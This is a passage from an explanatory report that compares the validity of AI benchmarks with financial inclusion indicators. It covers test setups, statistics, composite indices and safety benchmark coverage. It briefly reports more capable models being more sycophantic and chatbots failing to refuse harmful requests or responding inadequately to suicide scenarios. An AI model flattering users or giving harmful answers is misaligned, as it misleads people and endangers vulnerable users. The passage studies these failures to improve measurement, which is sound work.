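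The same arithmetic applies to faults in the test. If a website or tool fails once in every 500 steps, and each failure ends the task, a flawless agent would complete only about 90 percent of the tasks. The score then depends on how testers treat unfinished work. When a model cannot produce a full set of outputs, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts the remaining tasks as incorrect.

Caban cites a finding that agents that took no action passed 38 percent of the tasks in an airline booking benchmark. Some of the simulated customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid. In those cases the correct outcome is an unchanged booking, so an agent that does nothing gets the same score as one that correctly refuses.

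The customers in such tests are usually language models too. Caban describes a study that compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a set of retail tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Testing with them understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

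Caban suggests multiplying the shares of valid signal retained at each stage. If an evaluation loses 30 percent of the signal through poor tasks, 20 percent through simulation and 25 percent through judging, it retains at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42 percent. He presents this as a heuristic, and it assumes the losses are independent. If all three stages went wrong on the same tasks, the evaluation could retain as much as 70 percent.

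### The effect of the test setup

The test setup is everything around the model during a test, including the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the software that connects them, which AI developers often call a harness. The number of attempts alone can change a score greatly. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving each task on each attempt scores 50 percent with one attempt, but about 94 percent (1 − 0.5⁴) with four attempts if only the best one counts.

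ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

These percentages compare the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, rather than giving the share of games won. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public took part, and that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Because this median excludes people who gave up on the level, the baseline is more demanding than a typical participant's performance. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all the games, yet OpenAI's *How enabling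 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

OpenAI examined the setup in July 2026 because GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring poorly. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and a summary replaced the old material. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

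ARC Prize now publishes results for two kinds of setup. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the model uses the memory features its developer designed for it.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

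Replacing GPT-6 Astra with its successor added about 8 points on the standard setup, while switching from the standard setup to the adapter added 30 or more. GPT-6 Astra's best adapter run cost $19,000 and its best standard run $26,000, so the extra points did not come from more computation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the same table of results, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapter with its reasoning turned off, far above its score on the standard setup with reasoning at the maximum.

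The setup can even reverse a ranking. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent and Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent, so those scores must come from a different setup.

ARC Prize uses a common setup so that the benchmark measures the model, not the ingenuity of the people who build software around it. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with custom software built by hand, scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. This result is a good argument against software that contains a strategy for particular games, but a weaker one against the provider adapter, which only lets a model remember its earlier thinking. OpenAI replies that its own products use these memory settings, so a test without them evaluates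 a system that few customers have.

Both scores are legitimate. The adapter score is better evidence of what the model can do in its developer's products, while the standard score is better for comparing models under identical conditions. However, those conditions also test how well a model takes notes.

### The margin of error on a benchmark

Suppose a model solves 70 percent of 500 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample, the margin of error is

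1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.040

or 4 percentage points, so the range is 66 to 74 percent. As with a survey, this margin covers only the luck of the draw, not whether the tasks measure the right ability or whether the model had already met them in its training data. And because most developers do not pick tasks at random, it is often unclear what larger set of tasks the range refers to. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

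The margin-of-error formula is unreliable for scores near 0 or 100 percent. If a model never misbehaves in a safety test, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, however few cases the test includes. A better rule of thumb is that if something happens in none of n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A model with no failures in 300 cases could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1 percent, which would matter a great deal for a system with millions of users.

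Small differences between models are common. On some professional benchmarks, in areas such as tax and corporate finance, as little as 3 points separate the top 15 models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A 3-point gap can still be meaningful because the models take the same test. Suppose one model solves 70 percent of 500 tasks and another solves 73 percent. If they had taken separate random sets of tasks, the margin of error for the difference would be about 5.6 points. But if they took the same set, and the first solved 20 tasks that the second missed while the second solved 35 that the first missed, the margin would be 2.9 points, and the 3-point gap would be just large enough to be statistically significant.

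This calculation requires each model's result on each task, which an average does not contain. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* criticizes testers for routinely discarding these results once they have the average. The paper introduces a public archive of more than 10 million individual responses from 444 models, with a record of the test setup for each.

### Composite indices

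Developers decide which results to announce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's graphs for GPT-6.2 are, as always, somewhat selected to make its models look good. One remedy is for an outside organisation to run every model on the same benchmarks and combine the scores.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a prominent example. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each of which makes up 25 percent of the total. If s₁, s₂ and so on are a model's scores and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that add up to 1,

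index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

The weights within a category are unequal. In version 5.0, according to Raschka, the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15 percent of the whole index and GDP.pdf, a knowledge-work test, for 5 percent. A model would have to improve by 20 points on FrontierCode or by 60 on GDP.pdf to gain 3 points on the index.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. Fable cost $26.54 per task and Astra about $4. Mowshowitz points out that Fable leads only at its maximum setting and ties Astra at 62 one setting lower.

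Weights can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 50 in the other three categories, while model B scores 50 in coding and 62 in the others. With equal weights, B wins by 59 to 57.5. If coding counts for 40 percent and the others for 20 percent each, A wins by 62 to 57.2. No measurement can settle which weights are right, because that depends on what the index is for. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets their weights by how often each capability comes up in the real work of the field, so the weights have a stated purpose that a critic can check.

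A test's influence on the ranking depends on the spread of its scores as well as its official weight. If every model scores between 95 and 97 on a test with a weight of 15 percent, the test can separate them by at most 0.3 points in the overall score. A test with a weight of 5 percent and scores from 20 to 60 can separate them by 2 points. As models approach the maximum score on a test, it gradually stops affecting their order, even if its weight stays the same.

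Artificial Analysis replaces benchmarks that have become too easy, which makes its Intelligence Index hard to follow over time. On 31 May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 points and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on version 4.0, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). On version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June, they scored 56 and 43. The gap grew from 7 points to 13 because the index changed.

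For comparisons over several years, Artificial Analysis offers a separate Progress Index, which it estimates with item response theory. This method, from educational testing, treats a result as the outcome of a model's ability and a task's difficulty. In its simplest form,

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success, and one that is a unit better has a 73 percent chance. If enough tests overlap, the method can place models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The simple form assumes that a single ability explains all the results, so it treats the tasks as reflecting the construct. The Intelligence Index doesn't need this assumption because it defines "intelligence" as a combination of nine parts. But each time Artificial Analysis replaces a part, it also changes that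 definition.

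## Reviews of content: what the indicators leave out

Content evidence comes from comparing an indicator's questions or tasks with the definition of the construct. This requires no new data, so critics of account ownership and benchmark scores as measures often start with it.

### The dimensions of financial inclusion

Early definitions of financial inclusion covered access alone. Pesqué-Cela, Tian and colleagues, in *Defining and measuring financial inclusion*, describe how later definitions added use, cost and quality. Many policymakers also include the effect on people's lives. Asking whether someone has an account covers little of this:

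| Dimension | Meaning | Covered by account ownership? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | People could use a service if they wanted to | Partly |
| Use | People save, pay, borrow or insure themselves | Only for mobile money accounts, not bank accounts |
| Cost | Fees, travel and paperwork are manageable | No |
| Quality | Services meet customers' needs, and customers are informed and protected | No |
| Effect | People are better off | No |

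Ownership is an imperfect measure even of access, because some people could open an account but don't want one. Someone who lives next to a bank and prefers cash counts the same as someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest branch. The definition of inclusion in *Financial Inclusion* (Beck, 2016) also covers businesses, whereas the ownership rate counts only adults.

The organisations that chose the official indicators knew about these gaps. AFI's *Measuring Financial Inclusion* called quality important before the network added indicators for it. GPFI chose the G20 indicators mainly for the availability, sustainability and robustness of the data. In a 2016 survey of 47 central banks, which Pesqué-Cela and colleagues cite, over 80 percent collected data on access, but only about 20 percent collected any on the quality of services or the benefits to customers. The missing dimensions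 are therefore the ones that are hard to count, and they are not necessarily less important.

Some of this is changing. GPFI's *G20 Policy Recommendations for Moving from Financial Access to Usage* (2025) proposes a longer list of usage indicators for payments, credit, savings, insurance and remittances, including some indicators for which nobody yet collects international data.

### Composite indices and their critics

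Researchers have tried to fill the gap with composite indices, like those for AI models. Most follow a method that the economist Mandira Sarma adapted in 2008 from the United Nations' Human Development Index. It first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The researcher then weights the scores and combines them. Pesqué-Cela and colleagues object to how researchers choose the weights and combine the scores, and to the data they start from.

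Real figures show how much the weights can matter. Balliester Reis (2021), in *Socio-economic determinants of financial inclusion*, compares Finland, Sweden, Portugal and Spain. Suppose an index for these four countries had only two indicators, bank branches for access and loans for use. With the 2014 figures, Sweden and Portugal would score as follows:

| | Sweden | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Bank branches per 100,000 adults | 21.1 | 53.4 |
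| Adults with a loan from a financial institution | 28.7% | 11.0% |
| Branch score | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Loan score | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Index with equal weights | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Index with branches counting double | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Sweden is well ahead with equal weights, but Portugal overtakes it if branches count double. Some published indices use such weights. One by the economist Rashmi Arora gives bank outreach twice the weight it gives to ease of use or to cost.

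An index can also favour access unintentionally. If it has two indicators of access, such as branches and cash machines, and one of use, weighting the indicators equally gives access two-thirds of the total. Pesqué-Cela and colleagues find this fault in some existing indices. In others, the researchers gave accessibility a larger weight because the data on it were better. Better data make the number more trustworthy but don't show that accessibility matters more.

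The scale is also a problem because each score depends on which other countries are in the comparison. If Spain, which has the most branches of the four, were removed, Portugal's branch score would rise from 0.72 to 1.00 even if Portugal opened no new branches.

The second objection is that a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. Suppose country A scores 0.9 for branches and 0.1 for consumer protection, and country B scores 0.5 for both. A simple average gives each of them 0.5. A geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, gives A only 0.3 and leaves B at 0.5. Sarma's method, which measures how far a country is from a perfect score on everything, gives A 0.36. The simple average therefore lets A's high score fully offset its low one, while the other two methods let it do so only in part.

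The third objection is that many indices use national aggregates, such as total credit as a share of GDP, which are weak evidence of how many people have a loan. In a comparison that Balliester Reis cites, domestic credit to the private sector was 112 percent of GDP in Vietnam, where 21 percent of adults had a bank account, and 55 percent in the Czech Republic, where 81 percent did. Branch counts can also mislead. In 2014 Finland had the fewest branches per adult of the four countries above, yet every Finnish adult in the Findex sample had an account. Finns may need fewer branches because they pay by card and online.

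Balliester Reis therefore built an index from the answers of 451,372 Findex respondents to 11 yes-or-no questions. The weights came from a statistical technique, multiple correspondence analysis, so the researcher did not choose them. But weights derived from the data reflect statistical patterns rather than importance. Balliester Reis makes a similar point about an earlier index that combined survey answers with national aggregates, in which access got the largest weight because the aggregates varied more.

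The new index also has gaps. Balliester Reis defines inclusion as covering deposits, payments, credit, insurance and savings. She had to leave out insurance because the Findex covered it only in 2011, and payments because the answers were unsuitable. Six of the 11 questions are about borrowing, including one about borrowing for health costs, which may indicate hardship as much as inclusion.

The indices have done little to fill the original gap either. Pesqué-Cela and colleagues tabulate eight of them. Only one includes quality, through a measure of financial literacy, and none covers consumer protection or customer satisfaction. The indices mostly add detail on access and use.

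Using account ownership as the only measure avoids arguments about weights by giving one indicator all the weight. Its advantage is that everyone can see what it leaves out, whereas readers have to look up the formula behind an index value of 0.48. An index may still suit some purposes. AFI's *An Index to Measure the Progress of Financial Inclusion* presents its single number partly as a way to raise awareness among policymakers and the public, and debatable weights matter less for that purpose than for ranking countries.

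### "Finance for what?"

In the early days of microcredit, nearly everyone involved knew the purpose was to help people out of poverty. *What Gets Measured, Gets Managed*, by the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor (CGAP), makes the more basic complaint that access and use later became the proxies for success, and that the field's measurements no longer addressed the question "finance for what?" Beck likewise holds that financial inclusion is a worthwhile aim only to the extent that it improves welfare.

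CGAP supports the argument with Findex data from 2021. In low- and middle-income countries, 71 percent of adults had an account, but 55 percent could not raise emergency money within 30 days or would find it very difficult. These percentages add up to 126, so at least 26 percent of adults, more than a third of account owners, must have had an account and still faced this difficulty. The ownership rate therefore doesn't show that people can cope with an emergency.

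However, the figures do not show that the accounts were useless, because the same people might have been even worse off without them. Whether someone can find emergency money also depends heavily on income, so a country could improve on this outcome measure through a good harvest or higher wages, with no change in its financial services. This is a good reason to report outcomes alongside ownership, as Kenya does with an index of financial health, and to keep the two measures separate.

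### The review of 445 AI benchmarks

For AI, the largest review of content is by Bean and colleagues. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened the titles and abstracts and kept 522 papers that seemed to introduce a new benchmark. In a test on 50 papers, the model wrongly dropped one of the nine that belonged in the review. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers and kept 445.

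The experts filled in a questionnaire on each paper. It asked what the benchmark was meant to measure, where the tasks came from, how the scoring worked and what the authors claimed. Two experts independently reviewed a random sample of 46 papers, which shows how far the answers depend on who was reading:

| Finding | Result | Agreement between two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The paper defines what it measures | 78% of benchmarks | 54% |
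| The definition is contested | 48% of those with a definition | 49% |
| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | under 10% of benchmarks | 32% |
| The authors give evidence of validity | 53% of benchmarks | 54% |
| The claims fit the scope of the definition | 435 of 453 answers | 93% |

Some of the review's best-known findings are among its least reliable. Reviewers agreed 68 percent of the time across all the questions, but only 54 percent of the time on whether a paper defines what it measures. If two reviewers had each answered "yes" to that question at random 78 percent of the time, they would have agreed on about 66 percent of papers. The reviewers seem to have had different ideas of what a definition is, so the finding that 78 percent of papers give one is rough at best. Agreement on real-world tasks and on evidence of validity is a little better than it looks, because those questions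 had more than two possible answers.

The last row of the table favours the benchmark developers, because the reviewer thought that nearly every paper's claims stayed within its own definition. The 93 percent agreement is less impressive than it seems, since two reviewers who each said "yes" at random 96 percent of the time would agree almost as often. Still, if the finding is right, overclaiming happens mostly when developers choose an ambitious name for the construct or when other people cite the score.

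About 41 percent of benchmarks use some artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe, and 29 percent use only artificial tasks. Only 35 percent of the papers compare their results with those of similar benchmarks, and 32 percent give a human score for comparison.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to developers:

- define the phenomenon;
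- measure nothing else;
- choose representative tasks;
- acknowledge the limits of reused data;
- prepare for models having seen the tasks in training;
- use statistics to compare models;
- analyse the errors;
- justify the benchmark's validity.

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its developers said what they were measuring, wrote new problems and reported results over several runs, but they did not analyse the models' errors. The problems also test arithmetic, so a model that reasons correctly can still get a multiplication wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 12 × 37, and having the scoring software calculate the result. They also note that models do markedly worse on a fresh set of similar problems, probably because the originals had leaked into the training data.

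Despite these faults, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They have more doubts about using the score to measure logical reasoning.

The review covers safety less than capability. Alignment is the subject of 8 percent of the benchmarks, or about 36, compared with 18.5 percent for reasoning. Bean and colleagues also find that exams borrowed from people have a weakness in testing robustness, meaning whether a model's performance holds up when circumstances change. These exams seldom include the same question in several wordings, but language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so Bean and colleagues recommend adding such variations. The review omits benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, and everything since 2024, so its percentages do not describe the tests that developers now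 cite for their newest models.

### What safety benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. 170 of them, or 81 percent, test only for kinds of harm that the developers already knew about, with triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, and two look for wholly unforeseen ones. In 68 percent of the benchmarks, each test consists of one message and one answer, although a real conversation may turn harmful only gradually. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative, not precise.

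Only 34 percent of the benchmarks list the risks they leave out. This would be easy to fix, and it matters because a reader who sees a high safety score has no other way to know what the developers did not test.

Most safety benchmarks also don't measure how severe a failure is. HarmBench, for example, reports a single attack success rate across very different kinds of harm. About 79 percent of benchmarks rely mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

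Frequency is missing as well. In one test, the model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 percent of requests about self-harm and 4.9 percent of requests for hateful content, a ratio of about two to one. Yu and colleagues multiply these rates by how often each kind of request occurs in a collection of real conversations:

self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 = 1 in 100,000 requests
hateful content: 0.049 × 0.0014 = 7 in 100,000 requests

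By this estimate, users get hateful content about six times as often as harmful answers about self-harm. But a single harmful answer about self-harm could lead to a death, so the ranking might reverse if it accounted for severity.

To show what a fuller measure would look like, Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. It includes longer conversations, weights for severity, and accounts for how many teenagers use each chatbot. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59 percent and Claude's at 3 percent.

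A public health official might want the second number, but the first would be more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot. Adding content to the measure changed what it measures, as it did with the composite indices of financial inclusion.

To find out what an indicator omits, a reviewer needs a list of what it should contain. A reviewer can list the main financial services, but nobody can list every way an AI system might cause harm. A review can therefore find gaps in a safety benchmark but cannot show that the benchmark is complete. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) adds that safety concepts depend on values and context, whereas capability tests more often have answers that everyone accepts as correct.

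### From a gap in content to a wrong score

Evidence that an indicator has gaps shows that claims about the missing part are unsupported, but not that those claims are false or that the indicator's results are wrong.

A high score for "code generation" largely reflects performance in Python and a few other languages. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for about 70,000 tasks from more than 20 sets of benchmarks. The researchers searched for tasks on writing a function in various languages and had a language model judge whether each result was relevant. For Python, 87 percent of the results were relevant, compared with 29 percent for Java and 10 percent for Go.

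Suppose a model solves 80 percent of the Python tasks on a benchmark, and a company does 70 percent of its programming in Python and 30 percent in Go. If the model failed every Go task, it would solve 0.7 × 80 = 56 percent of the company's tasks. If it solved every Go task, it would solve 56 + 30 = 86 percent. If it did equally well in both languages, it would solve 80 percent, matching its benchmark score. Reading the benchmark's tasks cannot show which of these is true, so someone has to test the model on Go.

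How much a gap matters depends on whether the indicators reflect the construct or are components of it. Skills in Python and Go probably both reflect a general ability to program, so a test of one may be a good guide to the other. Researchers can check such assumptions by comparing scores across tests, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does for 56 benchmarks.

Insurance is part of financial inclusion, but account ownership does not measure it. If the countries with the highest account ownership always had the most insurance, the ownership rate might rank countries correctly, but it would still be wrong to say that the 79 percent of the world's adults who have an account are financially included in the full sense. AI safety also has several parts. A model that never writes insults may still help with a cyberattack, so a good result on one risk is weak evidence about another.

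Wide coverage does not make a score valid. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) reports that benchmarks for AI agents together cover 56.5 percent of the work domains in one classification and 85.4 percent of the skills in another. But a domain or skill counts as covered once a language model matches a single task to it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matches 452 public benchmarks to 24 of the 41 work activities in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The other 17, which are physical and managerial, have no benchmark.

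Some of the matches are very loose. "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21 benchmarks, including several versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, and WMT23, a translation test. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that developers need not only a representative sample but also a theoretical reason for their choice of tasks and for what they count as an error. Such a reason would be hard to find for measuring care with a translation test.

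## Statistical comparison: do measures of the same thing agree?

If two surveys ask adults in the same country whether they have an account, the results should agree apart from chance differences. Two benchmarks of reasoning should rank AI models in roughly the same order. When measures disagree, either at least one of them is faulty or they measure different things.

### One country, two ownership rates

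According to the Findex, 40 percent of Chilean adults had an account in 2011. At about the same time, interviewers recruiting door to door for a savings trial in southern Chile found that 74 percent of the 9,985 people they spoke to already had one (Dupas, Karlan and colleagues, *Banking the Unbanked?*, 2016).

Much of this gap probably comes from the counting rule. The Findex counts individuals, whereas the interviewers in Chile also counted respondents whose spouse had an account. If 40 percent of adults have accounts, and spouses' accounts are unrelated, then 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of couples have at least one. The real effect would be smaller because some respondents were single and spouses tend to be alike.

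Sampling doesn't seem to explain the rest. The interviewers worked in one of Chile's poorest regions and called during working hours, when many people with formal jobs were out, and both choices should have lowered their figure. The Findex may have missed some accounts in 2011. Its figure for Chile rose to 63 percent by 2014, a large increase for three years, although a state bank was making its free accounts easier to use around that time.

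In Malawi and Uganda, the researchers' figures are much closer to the Findex. They found accounts in 15 percent of Malawian households and 26 percent of Ugandan ones, compared with 16 and 20 percent of adults in the 2011 Findex. But the agreement may be partly luck, because counting households raises the figure and working in rural areas probably lowers it. If 16 percent of Malawian adults had accounts, about 29 percent of couples would have one, by the same arithmetic as for Chile. Since such differences in method can cancel out, two surveys can produce similar figures without measuring the same thing.

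FinDev Gateway (2025), a website on financial inclusion, tried to account for a 6.4-point gap between two surveys in Pakistan. The surveys differed in the areas they covered, how they selected respondents and how they defined inclusion. Adjusting the higher figure, from the development organisation Karandaaz, for all three differences lowered it by 8.5 points, to 2.1 points below the other. FinDev Gateway thinks this adjustment was probably too large, because the two definitions are hard to match. Differences in method can easily produce a gap of this size, but the exercise does not show which survey was more accurate.

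NextBillion, an online publication about business and development, argues that the Findex overstated borrowing in Jordan because it interviewed too few non-citizens. Non-citizens make up 33 percent of the population, and their households are seven times less likely to borrow from a financial institution. If 14 percent of Jordanians and 2 percent of non-citizens borrowed, the national rate would be 0.67 × 14 + 0.33 × 2 = 10 percent, but a survey that missed all non-citizens would give 14 percent. NextBillion also finds it odd that the Findex showed rapid growth in account ownership in Italy, starting from 71 percent, since Italy is not known for success in financial inclusion.

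The interview method may explain other gaps. In 2021, Gallup switched from home visits to telephone interviews in 67 economies, according to the World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2021*. A national survey that still visited homes would have reached some people the Findex missed because they had no phone.

These gaps are small compared with the gaps between surveys and provider records. Provider records can count the same person several times, as with mobile money in Botswana.

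Surveys can also agree closely on questions other than ownership. In the 2011 Findex, 88 percent of people without an account in Malawi and 83 percent in Uganda gave lack of money as a reason. Dupas and colleagues asked people who had not used the free accounts in their trial what prevented them from saving, and 89 percent in Malawi and 80 percent in Uganda said they were too poor. The agreement is reassuring because the questions and samples were different, but both surveys relied on what people told an interviewer, so comparing them cannot reveal an error they share.

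### Answers compared with bank records

In the same trial, Dupas and colleagues could compare answers with the banks' own records for people who had opened an account:

| Average per account holder | Survey | Bank records |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi, deposits in the last month | $0.55 | $1.77 |
| Uganda, deposits in the last month | $2.13 | $2.94 |
| Malawi, balance | $9 | $8 |
| Uganda, balance | $21 | $12.50 |

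Malawians reported less than a third of what they had deposited, and Ugandans a little under three-quarters. Large deposits were missing more often than small ones. With averages this low, a few forgotten large deposits lower the reported average a lot.

People seem more likely to have forgotten deposits or misremembered when they made them than to have hidden their savings from the interviewer. If they had been hiding savings, they should have understated their balances too, but on average they overstated them. Some of the extra money they reported may have been in other institutions, which the partner banks' records would not include.

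Asking about a single month caused a second problem, because the months before the interviews happened to be quiet ones. In Malawi, recorded deposits averaged $1.80 in those months, compared with $3 a month over the whole study. Multiplying the survey figure by 12 would give about $7 a year, whereas the records imply about $36.

These results mainly cast doubt on surveys that ask for amounts. They do not show that surveys measure account ownership badly, because having an account is much easier to remember than the amount of last month's deposits, and the trial did not check how many people wrongly said they had no account. Most Findex questions about use need only a yes or no for the past year, so they should be less prone to this error, though someone who made a single deposit ten months ago could still forget it.

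### How to look for abilities in a table of scores

There is no equivalent of a bank record for a model's reasoning ability. AI researchers therefore compare benchmarks with one another, often by factor analysis. Suppose that 100 models take two maths and two coding benchmarks, and that the scores have these (invented) correlations:

| | Maths A | Maths B | Coding A | Coding B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
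| Maths A | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Maths B | | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Coding A | | | 1 | 0.42 |
| Coding B | | | | 1 |

The analyst first looks for a single hidden ability, or factor, that could produce all six correlations. Each benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the benchmarks have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 reproduce the whole table. For the two maths benchmarks, for example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The factor explains 57.5 percent of the variation in scores, which is the average of the squared loadings. The table gives no evidence of two separate abilities, even though the benchmarks have two kinds of name.

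Now suppose the coding benchmarks correlated 0.80 with each other. The loadings predict a correlation of only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so 0.38 would remain unexplained, and the analyst would add a second factor for coding.

Adding factors always improves the fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. In parallel analysis, they generate random scores and keep a factor only if it explains more than the corresponding factor typically does in the random data. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first factor explained 9.53 benchmarks' worth of variation, above its threshold of 1.79. The second explained 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the researchers kept only the first.

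Many AI studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. This sum also includes variation specific to one benchmark, whereas factor analysis separates that variation out. For the table above, the first component explains 67 percent of the variation and the factor explains 57.5 percent, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

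Item response theory does for single questions what factor analysis does for whole benchmarks. The simple version, which Artificial Analysis uses for its Progress Index, describes each question by its difficulty. Kearns explains a fuller version with two more numbers:

probability of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here c is the probability of guessing correctly, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a question has five options, c is 0.2, and a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly 60 percent of the time. A model whose ability is one unit higher answers correctly 78 percent of the time if a is 1, and 96 percent if a is 3.

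### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A safety benchmark ought to measure something other than general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, provided the first large demonstration that many do not. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and calculated the first principal component, which explained 71 percent of the variation. Each model's position on this component became its capability score. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks:

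| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
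| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

(Higher scores mean safer behaviour throughout.)

ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench correlated with capability at least as strongly as the capability benchmarks correlated with one another, which was 0.68 on average. A developer could raise these scores just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. However, the more capable models were more sycophantic.

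The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. The usual approximation gives a range of about −0.1 to 0.6 for CrowS-Pairs and about 0.6 to 0.9 for ETHICS. The evidence that some safety benchmarks closely follow capability is therefore stronger than the evidence that the others are independent of it.

A high correlation with capability also doesn't prove that a benchmark fails to measure safety. More capable models may be safer in some respects, and Ren and colleagues accept that they are less likely to cause accidents. They object that such a benchmark cannot show whether safety research achieved anything beyond what greater capability would have brought anyway. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero.

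Whether calibration appears to track accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent sure. One measure of this, the root-mean-square calibration error, has a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, has a correlation of 0.96. Suppose model A is always 60 percent sure and is right 60 percent of the time, while model B is always 90 percent sure and is right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which gives 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B. Lower is better, so B gets the better score because it is right more often, even though it is no better calibrated than A.

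Later research on AI agents found a similar dependence on the formula. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether each was safe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly passes correlates only weakly with MMLU, at 0.04 to 0.32 depending on which organisation's models the researchers leave out. When the score gives equal weight to catching unsafe records, the correlation is 0.66 to 0.82. However, a model can get full marks on the first score by passing every record. A third formula, F1, gives no credit for passing harmless records. Under F1, giving every record the same verdict scored higher than five models that had some ability to tell safe from unsafe.

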